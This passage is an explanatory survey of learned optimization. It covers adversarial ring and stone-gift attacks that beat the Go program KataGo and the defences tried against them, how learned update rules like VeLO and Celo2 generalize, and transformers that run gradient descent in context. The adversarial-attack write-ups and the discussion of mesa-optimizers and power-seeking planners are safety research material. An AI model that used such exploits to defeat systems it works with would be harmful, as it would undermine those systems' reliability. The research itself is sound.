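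Small errors add up over a plan. Suppose a plan has four steps and each step requires these three judgements, making twelve in all. If each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all twelve are right with probability 0.99^12, or about 0.89. If unfamiliar inputs reduce the accuracy of each judgement to 0.9, the probability falls to 0.9^12, or about 0.28.

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Errors may be correlated, for example when one misread road sign spoils several judgements, and then the chance that all twelve are right is higher than 0.28. A planner also doesn't need every judgement to be exact. If the best route takes 30 minutes and the next best takes 45, estimates that are off by five minutes still rank them correctly. A system that replans after every step can also correct earlier mistakes.

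But choosing by score makes some errors worse, because a planner that picks the highest-scoring of many routes tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose each route independently has a 1% chance of being badly overrated. A driver who follows a fixed route faces only that 1% chance. If a planner compares a hundred routes, the chance that at least one is badly overrated is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and the planner will choose such a route if the error is large enough. A longer search would find more overrated routes.

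*TsuGO* (2026) gives some evidence of how these judgements fail. It audits a sample of language models' wrong answers to life-and-death problems in the board game Go, in which the task is to save or capture a particular group of stones. In some, the model never considered the correct line of play. In others, it lost track of the board over several moves, for example by forgetting which stones had been captured, or it judged a weak line decisive because it underrated the opponent's reply. These mistakes correspond closely to errors about options, consequences and value. The audit doesn't compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, so it shows that all of these judgements can fail but not whether unfamiliarity is the cause.

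### A search with a faulty evaluation

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, allows a more direct test. Its developer, David Wu, programmed a Monte Carlo tree search that relies on a neural network. The network's policy head suggests moves to examine, and its value head estimates the chance of winning from a position. The rules of Go are also programmed in, so KataGo computes legal moves and their effects on the board exactly. It has to learn only how good a position is and which moves deserve attention. A learned optimizer would also have to learn the rules and the search procedure, so KataGo should be the easier case.

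In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When the network played without search, their first adversary tricked it into passing too early and ending the game while behind. A rule against early passes stopped this attack completely.

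They then trained another adversary against the program with that rule. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step in growing the search tree. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing Go well.

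More search helped, but KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and it lost 72% with ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Errors in the value head explain much of this. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before the adversary captured the ring. If the network misjudges every position until just before the capture, a search has to reach the capture to detect the danger, because the earlier positions it compares all look winning.

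Wu theorizes that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works when the stones of a group branch like a tree and fails when they form a cycle. It might, for example, count the same liberties again on each trip round the ring. In a discussion on the *Go has been un-solved* page, a skeptic argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his theory, since KataGo handles those problems when there is no large cycle and fails consistently when there is one. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's activations diverged clearly in a few channels at layer 26 and showed no comparable pattern in earlier layers.

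Self-play is unlikely to repair such an error. In KataGo's training, the policy head learns to imitate the results of a search that relies on the value head. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied the same kind of training on Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough to compare a program's moves with perfect play. The programs became strong but did not reliably find perfect play. According to the paper, errors in the network's estimates affect the search results it later learns from. Extra training targets brought play much closer to perfect, especially in Chomp. A search can therefore rely on a flawed evaluation even in games the program has practised extensively.

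### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating a network that used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary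 by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a result at a higher search setting.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training against rings | ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
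| December 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on ring positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
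| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks require more compute, and the separately trained adversary won almost no games once the defended program searched more deeply. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but each defended program lost to some newly trained adversary, usually one with a new version of the ring. The rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against all the versions about equally well, whereas KataGo seemed to need to learn each version separately.

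Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that there are an enormous number of such situations, since the ring can be large or small, for example, and the group inside it can be alive or dead. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly thoroughly, but rings rarely come up, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to them. The transformer lost too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

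The gift attack has a different cause. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. His best guess was that the network learned to ignore the rule because it so rarely matters and the same shape is so often harmless. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so additional search fixes it more easily than the mistake with the ring.

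In all these games, KataGo kept searching in unfamiliar positions, and its moves depended on the search. Whether the failure was one of capability or of objective depends on what counts as the objective. If it is winning, KataGo pursued it incompetently. If it is the value head's estimate, which the search uses to rank moves, KataGo may have pursued it quite well while losing the game. The same ambiguity would arise in a learned optimizer if its internal objective were also a learned estimate.

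The attacks also involve positions that an opponent deliberately sought out, so they are weak evidence of how often a search would fail in new situations that nobody chose for that purpose. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In ordinary play, KataGo remains very strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start and said afterwards that he could not be confident of doing so consistently. An expert player on Wang's team, though not a champion, had learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

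## Networks trained on purpose to optimize other networks

KataGo's programmers wrote its search by hand and trained its evaluation. A trained update rule is instead given an exact evaluation and learns how to act on it. Engineers build such a rule to adjust the weights of another network, here called the target, so they don't have to look for an optimizer inside it. They can run it on tasks further and further from its training and see whether the target's error still falls.

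### The inner loop and the outer loop

Plain gradient descent changes each weight w of a network by

w ← w − αg

where g is the gradient (how fast the error rises as w increases) and α is a step size chosen by the engineer. A trained update rule replaces αg with the output of a network:

w ← w − U(g, s; θ)

θ stands for the rule's own weights and s for other information, such as a running average of past gradients. The inner loop applies the rule to a target for hundreds or thousands of steps. The outer loop scores the rule by the target's error, either averaged over the run or at its end, and adjusts θ to improve the score. This process is repeated over many targets. Since the same small network updates every weight in the target, engineers can apply it to a target of any size, though it may not work well at every size.

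### Familiar techniques with fitted settings

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained a separate learned optimizer on each of four tasks: linear regression, a standard test function with a steep curved valley, and two small classification networks, one of which recognized handwritten digits. The learned optimizers received only gradients. Each beat three common hand-written optimizers on its own task, even after the researchers had chosen the best of 2,500 settings for each hand-written one.

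The rules turned out to rely mostly on techniques that engineers already used. All four had learned momentum, which keeps part of the previous step:

v ← βv + αg, then w ← w − v

The learned rules also limited the effect of very large gradients (clipping) and took smaller steps after a series of large ones. Two of the rules changed their step size on a schedule, even when the researchers fed them gradients of zero.

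The settings of these techniques depended on the training task. In the curved valley, the rule clipped the very large gradients. The linear regression rule hardly clipped, because nearly all its training gradients fell in the range where its response was proportional to the gradient. Another rule trained on linear regression had learned almost nothing except momentum, and its α and β matched the best values for its training problems.

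A learned step size can fail on problems that differ from those in training. Suppose the error is ½cw², so the gradient is cw, and a rule has learned to subtract 0.1 times the gradient. If c is 10, as in training, one step takes w to zero, which minimizes the error. If c is 30, each step subtracts 3w and leaves −2w, so w goes from 1 to −2, 4, −8 and so on. The rule still follows the same procedure, but each step now increases the error. Hand-written gradient descent with α = 0.1 would fail in the same way, but its user could lower α. If a learned rule stores its step size in θ, the user may have nothing to adjust.

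Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this kind of fitting may worsen generalization. Their comparison shows that the settings match the training range, but measuring any loss of performance outside that range requires running the rules on new tasks.

### Larger targets and longer runs

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues described existing trained update rules as "brittle and ineffective at generalizing across diverse sets of problems". They trained a new rule on about 6,000 tasks, then varied the target network's width (the number of units in a layer), the batch size (the number of examples per step) and the size of the dataset. The rule sometimes worked well at widths and batch sizes outside its training range, but on small colour photographs it diverged when the target was too far outside that range. It could also train new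 update rules from scratch, a task unlike any it was trained on. It did this about as well as Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer, for 10,000 steps, after which the new rules got worse.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was a much larger attempt, which used about 4,000 TPU-months on the outer loop (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 fairly small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. It also did well on some kinds of network that were absent from its training, including object detectors.

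It did worse when targets were much larger or runs much longer:

- **Size.** VeLO fell behind hand-written optimizers on targets above about 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks were even a twentieth of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters it was unstable, and made less progress per step than an untuned competitor that saw a quarter as many examples per step.
- **Length.** Its training runs had at most 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did far better than a tuned competitor in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. With 200,000 or more, its results got worse even in absolute terms.
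- **Reinforcement learning.** Asked to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, VeLO did worse than Adam with one training method. With another, the robot learned only to stand still.

The VeLO paper counts any result not comparable to a tuned competitor as a failure, so some of these failures still involve a good deal of optimization. On a vision network of 650 million parameters, for instance, VeLO lowered the error, but not as well as Adam. The robot that stood still made no progress, and a diverging run makes the target worse. A single step is not enough to distinguish these cases. VeLO's outer loop scored only the final error, so the error can rise for part of a run that ends well.

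Extending a finished run caused a different problem. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that the user has to give VeLO the total number of steps in advance. VeLO uses the fraction completed to time its step sizes, and the error drops sharply just before the planned end. VeLO was never trained on fractions above one. When Metz and his co-authors extended runs on 620 tasks, continuing past the planned end was the worst of the methods they compared in 52% of cases. Restarting VeLO on the partly trained network often produced a large jump in error, since VeLO had only been trained on networks that started from random weights. Raising the planned total was the best way to continue in 49% of cases.

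How well a learned update rule works probably depends on whether its inputs and the effects of its updates resemble those in training. The rule may therefore do well on a task that looks new to a person and poorly on a longer run of a familiar task.

### Dividing by the width

An update that was sensible in training can be far too large in a wider target. A unit in a hidden layer adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Updates to the weights tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up too, and the total change grows with width. If the inputs have size 1 and each weight changes by 0.001 in the matching direction, the unit's total changes by about 0.13 at width 128, by 1 at width 1,024 and by 8 at width 8,192.

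Maximal update parameterization, or µP, removes this dependence. It sets the size of the initial weights, the scale of the final layer and the size of each update according to width. For hidden layers, the update becomes

w ← w − (1/n) · U(g, s; θ)

In the example, each of the n inputs now contributes 0.001/n, so the total changes by 0.001 at every width. Engineers had already used µP to transfer Adam's settings from small networks to large ones. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) worked out a version of µP for two kinds of trained update rule, including VeLO's design.

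They trained rules with and without µP on the same simple networks, of widths 128, 512 and 1,024, with the same amount of computation. On the training task, the simpler of the two designs diverged without µP at widths above 2,048. With µP, both designs kept lowering the error up to 8,192, the largest width tested. Across five tasks at the largest widths, the average ranks by training error after 5,000 steps were as follows, where 1 would mean first on every task:

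| Optimizer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Simpler trained rule with µP | 1.6 |
| VeLO's design with µP | 2.0 |
| Adam with µP | 2.6 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, without µP | 3.8 |
| Simpler trained rule without µP | 5.2 |
| VeLO's design without µP | 5.8 |

The rules with µP also trained 16-layer networks, about five times as deep as those used in training, and ran stably for 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as in training. These gains were surprising because the mathematics of µP covers only width. Thérien and colleagues suspect they come from keeping the target network's internal activity stable.

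Training the simpler rule took about 100 GPU-hours, and µP adds no computation. But the comparison with hand-written optimizers slightly favors the learned rules, because the researchers tuned the hand-written ones at width 1,024 and did not have enough compute to retune AdamW at every larger width. The "VeLO" in the table is also a version retrained with little compute. In slides for their conference talk, Thérien and colleagues report that the original VeLO still does better on tasks outside their rules' training distribution. µP fixes errors of scale, but VeLO apparently learned other things from its wide range of training tasks that the other rules could not learn from their narrower range.

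### Cheaper rules with more built in by hand

Other repairs vary the scale in training. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, trained a rule called Celo in 24 GPU-hours. They divided the target's initial weights by a random number τ and multiplied the weights by τ whenever the target used them. This leaves the target's initial output unchanged, but makes the gradients τ times larger and gives a given update τ times the effect. A few small tasks can thus supply a wide range of scales. Celo beat VeLO on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks, although its learned step-size schedule later failed on large tasks.

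In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) dropped the learned schedule and let the user set the step size. They also divided each update by its typical size, so that the network determines only the relative changes within a layer. Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on images of 8 by 8 pixels. It then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and also handled a run 25 times longer than any in training. In tests on a smaller language model, leaving out the random rescaling raised the final error from 3.81 to 4.42, and leaving out the division raised it to 3.96.

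These gains come with drawbacks. Celo2's users have to tune the step size again, and it needs more memory than Adam. It also uses Adam for some weights and borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer, that evens out the strength of an update in different directions. One comparison used a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in feeding a learned update into that step instead of momentum. Their final errors on a language model with 124 million parameters were 3.3559 and 3.3564. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned update made almost no difference to the final error.

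*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train learned optimizers for long runs. Outer loops usually restart each target from random weights, so a rule is trained mostly on early steps, while its small errors build up later. The paper's method saves a target's weights when its error is lowest and often restarts from them. This made training unstable, so the method first trains the rule to imitate a hand-written optimizer, then gradually phases out the imitation. Training the rule took under seven GPU-hours. A rule with Celo2's design trained this way beat Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion.

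### What carries over to optimization that nobody built in

Trained update rules show that a network can optimize well on its training tasks and badly, or not at all, on others, even though its weights stay the same. They also show that a learned procedure can keep running outside its training range, where a setting that worked in training makes it harmful. Either failure could happen in a learned optimizer that arises unintentionally. For example, a planner inside a network might weigh distance against traffic in a way that suits only the cities it was trained on.

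These repairs carry over less well to a search that arises unintentionally in training. Thérien and colleagues could divide the updates by the width of the network being trained because they knew which numbers were the updates and how they should scale. Nobody has that information about an unintended search. Training on more varied inputs is still possible, but VeLO remained unreliable on very large networks after 4,000 TPU-months of such training.

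A trained update rule has an easier task in some ways than an optimizer inside a network. A hand-written loop applies the rule as many times as the engineers choose, so the number of steps is not limited by what fits in a forward pass. The rule also receives a gradient computed from the target network's actual error at every step, while a planner inside a network has to evaluate its options itself. Even small transformers that seem to run gradient descent internally have to compute their own gradients. Trained update rules also refine one set of weights without comparing candidates, so they are weak evidence about searches that do compare them.

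In other ways the job is harder. VeLO trained networks with up to billions of parameters, in runs of up to hundreds of thousands of steps, and errors built up along the way. A search that fits in forty layers has far fewer steps over which errors can build up. The failure rates of trained update rules therefore can't serve as estimates for learned optimizers in general.

The rule keeps receiving the right objective through the supplied gradient, so most of these failures are failures of capability. But the rule can also add a bias that is not in the objective. The 2020 rule was trained to lower the error on held-out data, where small weights often help. It was then tested on the function ½(x − y)², which is lowest wherever x equals y. Adam went to the nearest such point, while the rule drifted along the line towards zero. The drift did no harm, since every point on the line is equally good,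 but it came from the rule's training and not from the gradient.

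## Transformers that fit a regression inside the prompt

Some transformers learn to refine an estimate step by step inside a forward pass, without the gradients and hand-written loop that engineers supply to a trained update rule. In the simplest experiments, each prompt lists pairs of numbers, such as x = 1, y = 2 and x = −1, y = −2, then gives a new x, and the transformer has to predict its y. All the pairs in a prompt come from the same linear function, y = wx. The slope w is 2 in this example, but it changes from prompt to prompt, so the transformer can't memorize it.

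Training adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce its average squared error over many such prompts. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network has to estimate each new slope from the examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most experiments use a list of numbers for x, with one slope per number, but a single number is enough to show the method.

Engineers choose the training task but not the method the network learns for solving it. The network could estimate the slope by gradient descent, calculate it with an exact formula, or compare the examples with slopes it stored during training.

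### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

For N examples, the squared error of a slope w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (y_i − w x_i)²

and a step of gradient descent with step size η changes the slope by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i

Starting from w = 0, the new slope is (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. Its prediction for a new input x_q is therefore

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i x_q)

An attention layer can compute exactly this sum. In such a layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all calculated from its contents. The layer scores the other tokens by multiplying their keys with the token's query, then adds up their values weighted by the scores. To carry out the gradient step, it works as follows:

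1. Each example is one token that holds both x_i and y_i. The new input is a token that holds x_q, with a zero in place of the missing y.
2. The new token's query is x_q and each example's key is x_i, so the score is x_i x_q.
3. Each example's value is y_i multiplied by η/N.
4. The layer multiplies values by scores, adds up the results, and writes the total where the zero was.

With the two pairs above, a step size of 0.9 and a new input of 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the y values gives 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the prediction is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The correct answer is 1.

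Standard transformers first pass the scores through a softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to one. The construction leaves out softmax because it needs scores that can be negative and can grow with the inputs. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention.

A second layer can take a second step if the first also updates the examples. After the first step the slope is 1.8, which predicts a y value of 1.8 for the pair (1, 2). The first layer subtracts this prediction from y, leaving (1, 0.2). The second layer fits a slope to the new pair, which brings the total slope to 1.98. Each step needs another layer, so the network's depth limits the number of steps.

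### What trained transformers do

A network that could run gradient descent this way might still learn to do something else. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained single layers of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, where each x was a list of ten numbers. On 10,000 new tasks, each trained layer made almost the same predictions as the hand-made construction.

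Different methods can produce the same predictions, so they also compared the weights. After correcting for differences in scale, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-made ones, and the resulting layer had the same error as a layer with either set. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain this by proving that, on linear regression data, a gradient step gives the lowest error that one layer of linear attention can reach.

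Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their predictions closely matched those of a variant that also rescales the inputs, shrinking them most in the directions with the most variance. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A step size that suits the first direction makes slow progress in the second. If the network multiplies the inputs in each direction by 1 minus half the variance, the variances become 0.25 and about 0.19, and a single step size suits both. A five-layer network matched this variant only after the researchers fitted two constants for each layer, and averaging its weights with the hand-constructed weights increased the error. The evidence about its internal method is therefore weaker than the evidence for a one-layer network.

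In these experiments, each token already contained a matching x and y. When x and y were in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to merge them in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. Training took about ten times as long.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to the way engineers train language models. Their transformers had to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turned each item into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had a new matrix. A single layer of linear attention again learned an almost exact gradient step.

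For standard seven-layer transformers with softmax, the evidence is less direct. Probes could read the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if the network gradually improves a prediction. As sequences got longer, the networks' error also fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a hand-designed procedure. But a probe shows only that information is present, and two different methods can have similar error curves. The researchers also replaced single softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. When each item was a long enough list of numbers, this changed the error little, except in the first layer, which merges neighbouring items. This result counts against an older explanation that the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it, since such copying relies on softmax.

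These results don't establish that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. The 2022 paper presents its mechanism as one of possibly many, and the 2023 paper limits its conclusions to synthetic data. A language model often has to work out what kind of task the examples show, such as translation or rhyming, while these transformers only fit one kind of function. Even for linear regression, researchers dispute which method transformers use. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, mention work arguing that transformers use second-order methods, which also account for how the gradient changes.

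### Whether this counts as optimization

Both papers by von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure mesa-optimization. Ordinary gradient descent meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, so a transformer that runs gradient descent internally may seem to meet it too.

Critics object that the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the layer contains no representation of squared error. The attention layer computes a single formula, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error, while some programs can take the gradient of any function a user supplies. To reduce the absolute error instead, the layer would have to replace each y_i − w x_i with its sign, +1 or −1, and no choice of weights lets a linear attention layer do that. The critics argue that if a system with one built-in formula counts as an optimizer, then so does every program, even a calculator.

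It is hard to say how much flexibility a system would need. A network might switch between three objectives depending on the prompt, or contain one number that researchers could change to alter its objective. Either would be easier to redirect than the attention layer, but neither could pursue every possible objective. This flexibility may matter less for safety than the critics suggest, because a planner with a fixed, harmful objective would still be dangerous.

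Another objection is that the layer makes a line fit some points better but doesn't predict what its output will cause. Most arguments that an optimizer would seek power assume that it scores its options by their effects on the world. Defenders of the broader usage reply that if optimization required scoring options this way, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not count either.

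The experiments are good evidence that networks can learn an iterative optimization procedure and that training sometimes favours one, but they are weak evidence about planners, because these transformers, like trained update rules, refine a single estimate without comparing alternatives.

### A learned step size on wider inputs

Because the procedure is so simple, one can calculate what happens on unfamiliar prompts. Let v be the average of x_i² in the prompt, which is the variance if the inputs average zero. If the examples contain no noise and the true slope is w*, then each step changes the error in the slope as follows:

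w* − w_new = (1 − ηv)(w* − w)

Suppose the training inputs always had variance 1 and the network learned a step size of 0.9. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the inputs instead have variance 4, the factor is 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6, so the error changes sign and grows with each step.

| Variance of the inputs | Factor per step | Error after five steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
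| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −119 |

The pairs (2, 4) and (−2, −4) still have a slope of 2, but their inputs have a variance of 4. The network's successive estimates are 0, 7.2, −11.52 and 37.15. The output depends entirely on the learned procedure, but each step increases the error, as with a trained update rule whose step size is too large. The squared error on the examples in the prompt also increases, so the procedure fails by its own objective as well as by the base objective. This happens whenever the variance is above 2/0.9, or about 2.2.

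von Oswald and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their 2022 experiments. They had trained their layers on inputs between −1 and 1 and then widened the range, and doubling the range makes the variance four times as large. The error rose sharply, and gradient descent with a step size tuned for the original range had the same rise. The match is further evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent, since another method would probably have failed differently.

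Steeper slopes do less harm than wider inputs. The factor 1 − ηv doesn't contain w*, so if every slope is ten times larger, the error is also ten times larger but remains the same fraction of the slope.

A step size of 0.9/v would keep the factor at 0.1 for any variance. The network could estimate v from the inputs in the prompt, but it would also have to divide by it. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it can at best approximate division over a limited range. The 2023 paper introduces a layer that does the division by design. For a single number x, leaving out a small correction for noise, it computes

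w = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i²

For the two pairs with variance 4, this gives 16/8 = 2, the correct slope. A two-layer network that combined this layer with ordinary softmax attention had lower error than every other network the researchers tried, including standard transformers with seven attention layers.

### Fitting the wrong pairs

A learned procedure can also work well on a kind of data it wasn't trained on. In the same 2023 study, von Oswald and colleagues took transformers trained only to continue sequences and gave them regression prompts in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had never trained on such prompts, yet their predictions improved as the prompt supplied more examples, though they were still less accurate than they could have been.

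In the training sequences, each item determined the next, so the networks had learned to pair every item with its successor. In a regression prompt, this produces the correct pairs, x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, but also pairs y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. A prompt with n examples gives n correct pairs and n − 1 false ones, and later layers fit all of them. The error even rises briefly before it falls, a pattern also observed in language models. The researchers trained a separator token and placed it after each example, which reduced the error considerably.

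Wide inputs cause a failure of capability, whereas the false pairs distort the objective, which the network may still optimize quite well. Adding layers would fix neither failure. It would increase the error further at variance 4, and with false pairs the network would fit the false pairs more closely.

### When one fixed step is enough

A fixed step size can cause errors even on prompts like those in training. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses sequences in which a hidden matrix W turns each item into the next without noise. W multiplies each number in the item by a complex number of absolute value 1, so a number that starts large stays large throughout the sequence.

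They mathematically analyzed the training of a single layer of linear attention, in an idealized form with very small training steps and a particular pattern of starting weights. They proved that the trained layer performs one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, if the first item of each sequence satisfies a condition on its averages. The condition holds, for example, if the numbers in the first item are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

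Even then, the layer usually predicts the wrong values. Let s be the squared size of one number in the sequence, and let η be the learned step size. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for that number is ηs times the correct value. If training sequences are long too, η is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶, where x is the number's starting value. For a normal distribution with variance 1, these averages are 3 and 15, so η is 1/5.

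The prediction for a number with s = 1 is then only a fifth of the correct value. The prediction is correct at s = 5 and 1.8 times the correct value at s = 9. Since s averages 1, the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. Training settles on such a small step because large numbers produce the largest squared errors and so have the most influence on the step size.

The prediction is right in every sequence only if ηs equals 1 for every nonzero number, which in effect means that all nonzero starting values must have the same size. Zheng and colleagues proved that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the layer to recover the pattern, given the earlier assumptions and long enough sequences. In their example, the first item has a single nonzero entry, either c or −c. Training then gives a step size of 1/c², and the predictions approach the correct values. Simulations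 with items of five numbers agreed with both results.

If the first item is always a list of ones, the earlier condition fails, and they proved that training does not lead to plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it leads instead to a version of gradient descent that treats different directions differently. All these proofs are for one layer, and a deeper network could correct some of the error left by a first step.

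### From memorized tasks to a general procedure

So far the network has had to fit a new function in every prompt. If the training prompts use only a few functions, it can memorize them instead of learning a general procedure. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two idealized predictors. The memorizing predictor uses only the tasks in the training set, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. The generalizing predictor uses every task that the researchers could have drawn for training.

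Suppose the training prompts used only the slopes −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a new prompt has a slope of 3. Every example in it is x = 1, y = 3, and both predictors are built for noise with variance 1. After one example, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of about 1.8, while a generalizing predictor with a standard normal prior over slopes estimates 1.5. After nine examples, the estimates are 2.0 and 2.7. The memorizing predictor is slightly more accurate at first, but its estimate can never exceed 2, the largest slope in training.

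The memorizing predictor is in one way more like a search, since it scores a list of candidates and favours the best. It fails on the new slope because the list is too short. The generalizing predictor uses a formula and doesn't compare candidates. Comparing candidates therefore doesn't guarantee better generalization than a direct calculation. However, these descriptions cover only behaviour, and a transformer whose predictions match one of them may compute its answer differently.

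Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the length of training in three settings: linear regression, classification, and predicting which balls come out of an urn. With few tasks, the transformers behaved like a predictor that had memorized the training tasks, and with many they behaved like one that generalizes to new tasks. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and memorized later, so longer training made them worse on new tasks.

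The paper explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It models the odds that favour the memorizing predictor as

log(odds) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − C(D)

The terms are as follows:

- N is the number of training steps and D the number of training tasks.
- ΔL(D) is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is on the training tasks.
- C(D) is the penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.
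- α and γ are constants fitted to the experiments, and a third fitted constant affects C(D).

Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. As training continues, the memorizing predictor's advantage in accuracy counts for more and can eventually outweigh the penalty, so the network switches to memorizing. More tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex and usually reduce its advantage, which delays the switch. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling C(D)/ΔL(D) would mean four times as much training before the switch. If the two predictors gave almost the same answers on the training tasks, the switch might never happen in practice.

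With only three fitted constants for each setting, the model predicted the transformers' outputs well, explaining about 97% of their variation in linear regression. Wider networks memorized more readily, which the model captures as a smaller penalty for complexity. But the researchers fitted and tested the model on sequences from the training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown.

In this model, the transformer's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, with weights set by the odds. A network can therefore partly generalize and partly memorize. The weights depend on training and are the same for every prompt, so the model doesn't describe a network that switches methods from one input to the next.

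### How different the training tasks have to be

Training on many tasks may not help if they are all alike. Goddard and colleagues represented each task as a list of ten slopes with a fixed overall size, which amounts to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a central one, then tested them on all directions. An angle of 180° includes every task, while 15° includes only tasks that are similar to each other.

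Transformers trained on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Those trained on larger angles did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite to the central one. The threshold was about 135° with added noise of variance 0.25 and in a classification task. It stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers.

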